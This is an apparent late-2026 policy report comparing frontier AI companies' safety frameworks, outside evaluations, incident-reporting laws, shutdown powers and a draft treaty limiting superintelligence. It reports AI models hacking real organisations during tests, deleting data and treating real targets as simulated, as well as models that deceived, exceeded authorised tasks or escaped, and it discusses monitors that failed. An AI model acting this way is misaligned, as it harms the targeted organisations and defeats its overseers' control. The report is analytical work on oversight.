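Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Approved researchers can get exemptions. Staff look for new tricks that get past the classifiers, and the company pays outsiders who report them. Anthropic also guards the model against theft, because a thief could run it without the classifiers.

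Finally, Anthropic's experts write up the risks and other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" then decide whether the analysis is good enough and whether to go ahead.

A second threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if the model could replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whose help a well-funded team would otherwise need. Anthropic recommends that every developer at this level have security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, but itself promises only to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise governments on detecting such threats.

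### How the frameworks differ

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI that improves itself. Each area has two levels. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around "Critical Capability Levels". In April 2026, the company added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers this one of the update's main improvements.

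| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main thresholds | Known and new biological or chemical weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Critical levels in each area of risk, with lower tracked levels in some |
| Who decides | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body |
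| If safeguards are not ready | Promises to delay only in certain competitive situations | No release at High, and safeguards needed during development at Critical | No wide release until the internal body approves a case for safety |

In all three companies, the people who make the decision work for the company or sit on its board. According to the analysis of Google DeepMind's framework, the new governance section is thin and still relies on internal judgement. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' policies, adds that Google DeepMind admits some of its monitoring tools are unfinished, and that its security measures will be fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts similar ones.

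OpenAI also allowed for an exception when it updated its framework in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system.

Meta and xAI have policies too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds conditions for halting development in eight, including Meta's. This fits Mark Zuckerberg's view that a worried company can pause on its own. xAI's policy is not one of the eight, or one of the nine that state how often the company will test its models, but it includes arrangements for accountability. METR's count does not measure how firm the conditions are. It includes Anthropic's policy, although Anthropic's promise to halt now depends on what its competitors do.

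Thresholds are hardest to define for recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Doubling means two years of progress happen in one. If a normal year brings the equivalent of nine times as much computing power, a year at double the pace brings 9 × 9 = 81 times as much.

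Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it in July, saying the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Under the July version, AI could speed up research enormously without crossing the second part of the threshold, if something else, such as a shortage of computers, kept overall progress from accelerating. That is reasonable for a threshold meant to detect a runaway process, but it also means a company could depend heavily on AI to do its research, and so have trouble checking that work, well before the strictest safeguards applied.

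### Anthropic gives up its unilateral pause

Anthropic promised in the first version of its policy, published in September 2023, to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and on 24 February 2026 it replaced this promise with separate lists of what it will do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

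Anthropic argued that stopping alone could leave the world less safe, and that it would lose its chance to do safety research on the most capable models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic still commits itself to delay in two situations, both of which concern models that cross the threshold for automated research:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is about to catch up. It will then delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe, unless it loses its lead.
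- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Such a race is likely, since leads are only a few months, and it puts a company under the most pressure to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In April it clarified that it remained free to do so, but this is not a commitment, since every company is free to pause.

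The argument about careless rivals is sound but incomplete, and the new version is more honest if Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway. However, the old promise put pressure on Anthropic to get safeguards ready in time, because failure would have stopped its work. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress, and missing a goal is embarrassing but doesn't stop its work.

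Other parts of the new policy are stricter. Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of all its released models and some internal ones, explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify those risks. At least 200 employees must see each report without redactions. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic promises that no contract will stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

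### Holding back Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic did hold back a model. It cited a leap in hacking ability and gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had a comparable tool.

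In June, researchers at Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The leap Anthropic reported was therefore real in at least one respect, though the researchers were less sure how much better the model was at finding flaws.

The head start lasted only two months. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Two months may be enough to fix a widely used program, but many hospitals and small companies take longer to install fixes.

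None of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy is specifically about hacking, so the company's decision to restrict Mythos Preview seems to have depended more on its managers' judgement than on a rule written in advance. The managers could therefore respond to a danger that had no threshold of its own, but outsiders could not have predicted their decision and cannot be sure they would make it again.

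### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI's framework has a threshold for hacking, and the company acted on it in August 2026. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached this level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

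The attack on Hugging Face by other OpenAI models had come to light a few weeks earlier. On 18 August, OpenAI described its response to both problems in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model earns rewards for good results, on the newest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff looked for evidence of alignment in smaller runs.

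OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had not previously covered every training run in which models used tools. Automated detectors now look for suspicious activity and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of finding it. If staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. A fast AI agent could do a lot of damage in an hour, so the monitoring does not replace secure barriers. It also adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

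On 1 September OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level. OpenAI had followed its framework by tightening security when testing led it to suspect that the model had crossed the threshold, before it was certain. But none of the models that attacked Hugging Face had received the Critical label. Models below that level had already escaped, so a company that relied on that threshold alone would have tightened its security too late.

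Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

This is some of the best evidence that a company will give up a product for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence for the framework, because the published thresholds mainly concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. OpenAI had said in August that it needed an approach beyond the framework. The commercial sacrifice was also limited, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A deceptive model that ignores limits may also be a poor product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to give it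 up too.

### When the tests themselves caused harm

Anthropic's preparations failed during tests meant to reveal dangers in its models. Before releasing a model, the company gives it hacking exercises in which it has to retrieve a secret from a target computer. In four cases, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during these exercises.

An outside supplier had built all the exercises. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had configured the test environment wrongly and the connection was open. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, as is usual in such tests. Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents in September 2026:

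- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to a public library that programmers use. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack, because the company had a name similar to that of the fictional target. It downloaded users' data and deleted records.
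- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real. When Anthropic reran the situation, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic found the first three only when it searched its records in July, after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident. That search missed the fourth, which dated from January and went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

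Closing the internet connection correctly would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic at first described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude repeatedly called the internet a simulation. By September, Anthropic had instead concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified finishing the task, and had been reckless about the consequences. When researchers gave Mythos 5 clearer evidence that the targets were real, the model acknowledged that it might do harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

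A separate incident supports the revised view. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test. The model again took unauthorised actions, so the open connection cannot fully explain its behaviour.

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company had never set a test that had no permitted solution and contained signs both that it was real and that it was simulated. It has since added one, but says that other gaps probably remain. In a simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took that action only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so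 it is hard to know what they would do to a real target.

Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught them reliably. Another kind, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, can repeat the model's mistakes. It missed the worst case because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing was real.

Companies often defend their precautions by saying that several layers of protection would all have to fail. If four independent layers each fail 10% of the time, they all fail together once in 10,000 cases. But if a test removes one layer on purpose and a configuration error removes another, the remaining two both fail once in 100 cases. In these incidents, Anthropic had to rely mainly on Claude's own restraint, the layer it understood least.

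Anthropic found no sign that the models involved in these failures had cooperated with each other, hidden their actions or pursued anything but their assigned task. It thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked the model to attack anything. The incidents are much stronger evidence that companies overlook faults in their models than that the models are about to seize power.

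### What outsiders may see and publish

Companies can misread their own tests, which is a good reason to let others check them. METR did this early in 2026, when several companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored those models. METR could publish only the non-public information that the companies approved, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

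On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. Under a separate agreement, METR is investigating the four hacking incidents, initially for eight weeks. It can speak to Anthropic's employees and examine records from outside the period of the incidents.

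Sam Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI is instead giving four organisations access for particular projects, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of these arrangements.

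| Assessor | Subject of the assessment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | METR sets its priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
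| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. In Apollo's case, OpenAI can remove even the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the findings.

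Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Many safety researchers agreed, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed the project, perhaps too much for Apollo to determine whether the models could act against users.

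The difference between the two kinds of access matters most when an assessor finds nothing wrong. That result gives the public some reassurance if she could look anywhere, but if the company chose which records she could see, there may be problems in the records she didn't see. Apollo's right to explain what it could not examine is valuable because it stops OpenAI from presenting a narrow check as a broad one.

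Companies also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Full access would expose trade secrets and perhaps methods that an attacker could use, and each additional person with access makes theft a little easier. But these reasons justify careful vetting and secure offices more than they justify excluding whole subjects from an assessment. Even the METR staff at Anthropic can only report a danger and have no power to stop a training run.

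### Can voluntary commitments survive competition?

Sceptics can cite the companies' own documents as reasons not to rely on these commitments. Anthropic no longer promises to stop if other companies don't, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is careless, and Google DeepMind says the full benefit of its security measures depends on other companies. Each of these conditions is understandable, but together they could let every company lower its standards because it expects the others to do so.

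The same problem affects what Anthropic calls *marginal risk*, the danger a company's model adds to that already posed by other companies' models. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and any one of five similar models would raise it to 5%. The first company to release its model adds four percentage points, and the rest add almost nothing because the attacker needs only one model. If each company expects another to go first, all five can sincerely say their own model adds little risk.

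Anthropic has tried to guard against this. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company created to help keep it to its mission, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and admit when the overall danger is high. These rules make the reasoning visible and harder to abuse, but the board could still accept the argument every time.

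Defenders of voluntary commitments have a better case than they did a year ago. In 2026 OpenAI interrupted training at what it called "great cost" and withheld a model it had planned to sell, while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview and later postponed a training run. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Published promises also give employees and journalists a standard for judging a company. NPR could report that OpenAI had fallen short because Altman had said publicly what he would do. Frameworks can influence governments too, and GovAI notes that laws in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

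These examples suggest that companies will accept delays of weeks or a few months when they can see a specific fault or danger. They do not show what a company would do if it needed two years to make a model safe and a competitor needed only three months to catch up. No company has yet faced that choice, and Anthropic changed its policy so that it would not have to commit in advance to what it would do.

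Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims that voluntary promises are enough. Anthropic thinks independent bodies should ultimately decide whether a developer's case for safety is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for both collective action by the laboratories and government measures that change their incentives. Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down rests on the same view.

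### What no framework provides

No company has a proven method for keeping a superintelligence under human control. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It suggests monitoring, restrictions on access and tests for deception. These may help, but nobody has shown that they would work on a system much more capable than the people using them. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

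It also recognises that by that stage AI systems may be doing much of the research on whether AI is safe, and may be capable of manipulating the results. A company that used one model to certify another would then need an independent reason to trust the first. The incidents of 2026 showed that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead a monitor even without an attempt at concealment.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the news about GPT-6.1 Astra broke, says that developers should have to produce similar documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because AI models behave in new and complicated ways at each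 level of capability. Aircraft designers can rely on decades of measurements of how metal bends and breaks, but AI developers have no comparable science for predicting what goals a larger model will have.

The frameworks also do not specify how much risk is too much. Anthropic promises to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, but its policy sets no maximum chance of catastrophe. Its leaders could decide that the prospect of new medicines justified a 1% chance of disaster. An outside assessor could dispute that estimate but would have no power to overrule the decision.

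In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, one on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies might then avoid the problem of controlling a vastly superior system by not building one. But to enforce the limit, they would have to measure capability reliably before a model passed it, and every developer would have to accept the same limit.

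## What can governments and societies prepare?

Governments have so far prepared mainly to find out about dangerous AI. Laws in California and the European Union require the largest developers to publish or submit safety plans and report serious incidents, and a New York law will do much the same from January 2027. In the United States, a power designed specifically to stop a dangerous model in an emergency has only been proposed. Societies also have older defences, such as disease surveillance and food reserves, which would help in almost any disaster but probably least against a superintelligence.

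| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar, with faster reports | Signed, in force from 1 January 2027 |
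| US export-control directive | Barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | Imposed 12 June 2026, lifted 30 June |
| California's emergency shutdown power | Lets the state stop a dangerous model | Recommended in November |
| Federal shutdown powers | Let national officials do the same | Several proposals in Congress |
| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders, Casar) | Outlaws its development | Introduced in September |
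| Treaty on superintelligence | Limits training, chips and research worldwide | Researchers' draft |

### What the danger looks like now

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 is the closest thing governments have to a shared assessment of AI. Yoshua Bengio led it, and more than 100 experts contributed. They found that AI already helped attackers find software flaws and write malicious code. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts judged that existing systems were not capable enough to permanently escape human control, but were getting better at relevant skills such as working alone for long periods. They also warned that models increasingly distinguished tests from real use, which makes good test results less reassuring.

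Part of this assessment is already out of date. In February the experts knew of no cyberattack that an AI system had carried out entirely by itself, but by the summer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real organisations during tests. The conclusion about loss of control has held up better, since the developers could still switch those models off. Hospitals and power companies therefore need better protection against cyberattacks now, while governments may still have some time to prepare for systems that resist being switched off.

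### Disclosure and testing laws

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic calculations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model in Europe. An American company under such an order could still use the model at home to build a better one.

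The California and New York laws apply from 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) compares the two laws. Both require a published safety framework, but developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, a developer in New York must alert the authorities within 24 hours. Every three months, large developers must also send a new state office a summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in using their models internally. This requirement is valuable because a company could automate much of its research with a model it never releases.

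The definitions leave a large gap. New York defines a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, one of the most alarming AI incidents so far, is not known to have hurt anyone. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report it to New York only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

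A deadline also doesn't help until somebody notices the problem. New York's 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to believe that an incident has happened, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its models. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of that revenue, compared with 3% under the European rules.

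Government institutes can look for faults that a company has missed. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test companies' models. When the UK institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5, for example, it found further unauthorised actions. But both institutes need the developer's agreement to test a model, and neither can block a release.

### Eighteen days in June

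In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by using export controls, which were designed for something else. On 12 June, three days after the models were released, it ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could be sure of complying only by switching both models off for every customer.

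The order did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, reported much the same. The company said the technique had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which were already known and could be found by other public models. It added that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt almost all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government had not published its evidence.

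Export controls were a poor fit for this danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. Egan (2026), a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted them on 30 June after a review.

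The episode showed that officials can get a commercial model switched off very quickly if its developer cooperates, and that they badly need a proper procedure. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release, then ordered the restriction three days after the model came out. Anthropic says it would support a legal power to block unsafe releases if the process were transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

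### Who could order a shutdown?

Members of Congress have suggested several such powers. A bill that Representative Ted Lieu sponsored in July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). The attack by OpenAI's models prompted the bill (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). On 19 November a bipartisan group of three representatives outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let officials stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Its sponsors were still working on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

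Much of the argument in Congress is about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed including a power to block unsafe models in a draft that would also override state laws. An earlier House draft would have overridden them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). One national rule would spare companies from conflicting duties, such as the two reporting deadlines, but it would leave the public less protected if it were weaker than the state laws it replaced. On 16 September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in asking the Senate for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to go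 further. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want states to have that freedom.

Legislators must also decide how severe an emergency has to be before the government can act. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a draft that would limit government action to imminent, catastrophic risks. Critics complained that the draft let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. A high threshold would protect companies from vague orders like the one in June. In a loss of control, however, a shutdown may stop working very soon after the first undeniable sign of danger.

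California may act before Congress. In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new AI safety plans, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) lists state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, and powers to shut down AI in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement. These would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all headquartered in the state. The recommendations are not yet law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework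 as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

### Planning for a loss of control

A shutdown order works only on computers whose owners obey it. If a model runs in its developer's data centre, staff can switch it off. If anyone can download the model, thousands of copies may already be running on private machines. If a model has copied itself to hacked computers, investigators have to find every copy, and the model may be making new ones while they search.

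A useful emergency plan would therefore specify who can order a shutdown, which cloud companies to call, and how to isolate infected networks. It would also have to keep hospitals and power grids running without the AI services they depend on, because officials might otherwise hesitate to switch anything off. Governments have rehearsed their responses to ordinary cyberattacks for years, and much of that experience would apply here. Elika Somani and colleagues published proposals in 2025 for emergencies in which people lose control of an AI system, but planning for these is still far less developed than planning for cyberattacks.

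Governments also need to be able to warn each other. If an escaped American model attacked Chinese power stations, officials in Beijing might think it was a deliberate act of war. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the American and Chinese armed forces have had a telephone link since 2008. Both could carry a message about AI, but they have no agreed procedure for proving that an attack was an accident. Researchers have proposed dedicated contacts for AI incidents, with technical staff who could exchange evidence. These would cost very little and would be useful even to governments that reject any limit on AI development.

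### Defences that help whatever the cause

Some preparations, such as early detection, work the same way whether a disaster begins with a terrorist, a faulty AI system or nature. Suppose the number of people infected with a new disease doubles every four days. If laboratories that test sewage for unfamiliar genetic material notice it 12 days sooner, infections will have doubled three fewer times, and an eighth as many people will be infected when the response begins. Good masks and ventilation then slow the spread even if nobody has identified the disease, and give researchers time to produce a vaccine.

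The aim for infrastructure is to let essential services survive a successful attack. A water company can keep manual controls and train people to use them, and a hospital can store copies of its records on machines with no network connection. Reserves of food, fuel and medicine can supply people while repairs continue, but they are less useful if transport has also failed and they are stored far from the people who need them.

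| Preparation | Threats it would blunt | Why it might fail against a superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Disease detection, masks, vaccines | Natural and engineered pandemics | It could design diseases to evade them, or release several at once |
| Manual controls, offline copies, fast repairs | Cyberattacks, AI errors, power cuts | It could find new flaws faster than people fix them, or manipulate staff |
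| Food and medical reserves | War, broken supply chains, the aftermath of a pandemic | It could prevent survivors from rebuilding |

The last column of the table describes an opponent that studies the defences and adapts. If a society has a 95% chance of withstanding each of 20 independent attacks, its chance of withstanding all of them is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that adequate defence is infeasible. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may have the new tools first. They also expect a superintelligence to invent kinds of weapon that nobody has prepared for, and call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one would be both catastrophic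 and too hard to stop. This claim is speculative because it concerns technologies that do not exist, but the argument that attackers may have new tools first does not depend on new kinds of weapon.

Resilience is worth having even if superintelligence is the main fear. A dangerous AI system that is not yet overwhelmingly capable would need money, computers and perhaps a laboratory. Secure networks and checks on synthetic DNA orders would make those harder to get, and could give people more time to notice what was happening.

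### Private shelters and stockpiles

Households can prepare for the milder disasters. In 2025 the European Commission encouraged people to keep 72 hours of supplies, which would last through many power cuts or a cyberattack on shops and banks. A few weeks of food, water and essential medicine would let a family stay at home during the worst of an outbreak.

A remote shelter might protect its owners for longer, if they reached it before being infected and had people who could repair the equipment. They would eventually need new supplies, and a superintelligence that controlled the world outside could wait for them to run out or find them first. Sam Altman told The New Yorker in 2016 that he kept guns, gold, antibiotics and gas masks, and had land in California he could fly to. In 2023 he acknowledged that none of this would help if AGI went wrong.

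### The draft treaty

Scher and his three co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Nate Soares is president. In November 2025 they published the text of a treaty that would stop anyone from building a superintelligence until it was safe to do so, which they think could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. The limits depend on how much computation goes into training a model:

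| Training computation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Under 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only listed methods |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, apart from special exemptions |
| Further training of an existing model, over 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold at which New York's law begins to require documentation. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed that level by mid-2025. People could keep using existing models, and researchers could still develop AI for specific purposes such as diagnosis or drug discovery.

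To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would require each country to register every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a chip for training AI, and place it in a monitored building within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A small unregistered cluster could therefore train harmless models but would be too slow to train prohibited ones in practice.

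Intelligence agencies can find very large data centres by their size and electricity use. New chips are also fairly easy to track, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Small clusters are harder to find. According to the draft itself, detecting fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult, although the limit is 16.

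At each registered site, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and repeat some of the declared calculations to check the results. They could also require slow cables between chips. A finished model can answer questions over slow connections, but large-scale training requires chips to exchange data much faster.

Limits on computation alone would not work for long, because the amount needed for a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, few enough that nobody would have to report it. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview scientists who used to do such work, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

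### Objections to the treaty

A government that suspected cheating could request a surprise inspection, and the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require consensus on an executive council whose only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own secret laboratory. Each country would keep its own spies and satellites, and a refusal would look suspicious, but the veto is a serious weakness in a treaty between rivals that do not trust each other.

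This matters more because the draft allows countries to use force as a last resort. A member with credible evidence of an attempt to build a superintelligence could sabotage or bomb a data centre, even in a country that had never signed the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. But Iran, unlike China, Russia and the United States, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A mistaken strike on a nuclear power could cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The council would review each attack afterwards, but here too either founding member could block criticism of itself.

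Many people would object to governments tracking scientists and deciding which research is legal. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology ever made. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon but a poor one to someone who thinks it is far off, because the surveillance would begin at once.

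The treaty would also deprive patients and businesses of the benefits of more capable general models, perhaps for decades. Whether that is reasonable depends on the level of risk, which experts disagree about. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but superforecasters put the chance at less than 1% by 2100.

The draft leaves existing models in use because, in August 2025, they did not seem able to contribute much to building a superintelligence. It warned that once models could automate much of AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people used them as well as how companies trained them. By September 2026, Dario Amodei was saying that recursive self-improvement had already sped up progress. A treaty signed now would probably need those more intrusive checks, which nobody has shown to be practical.

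### Washington and Beijing

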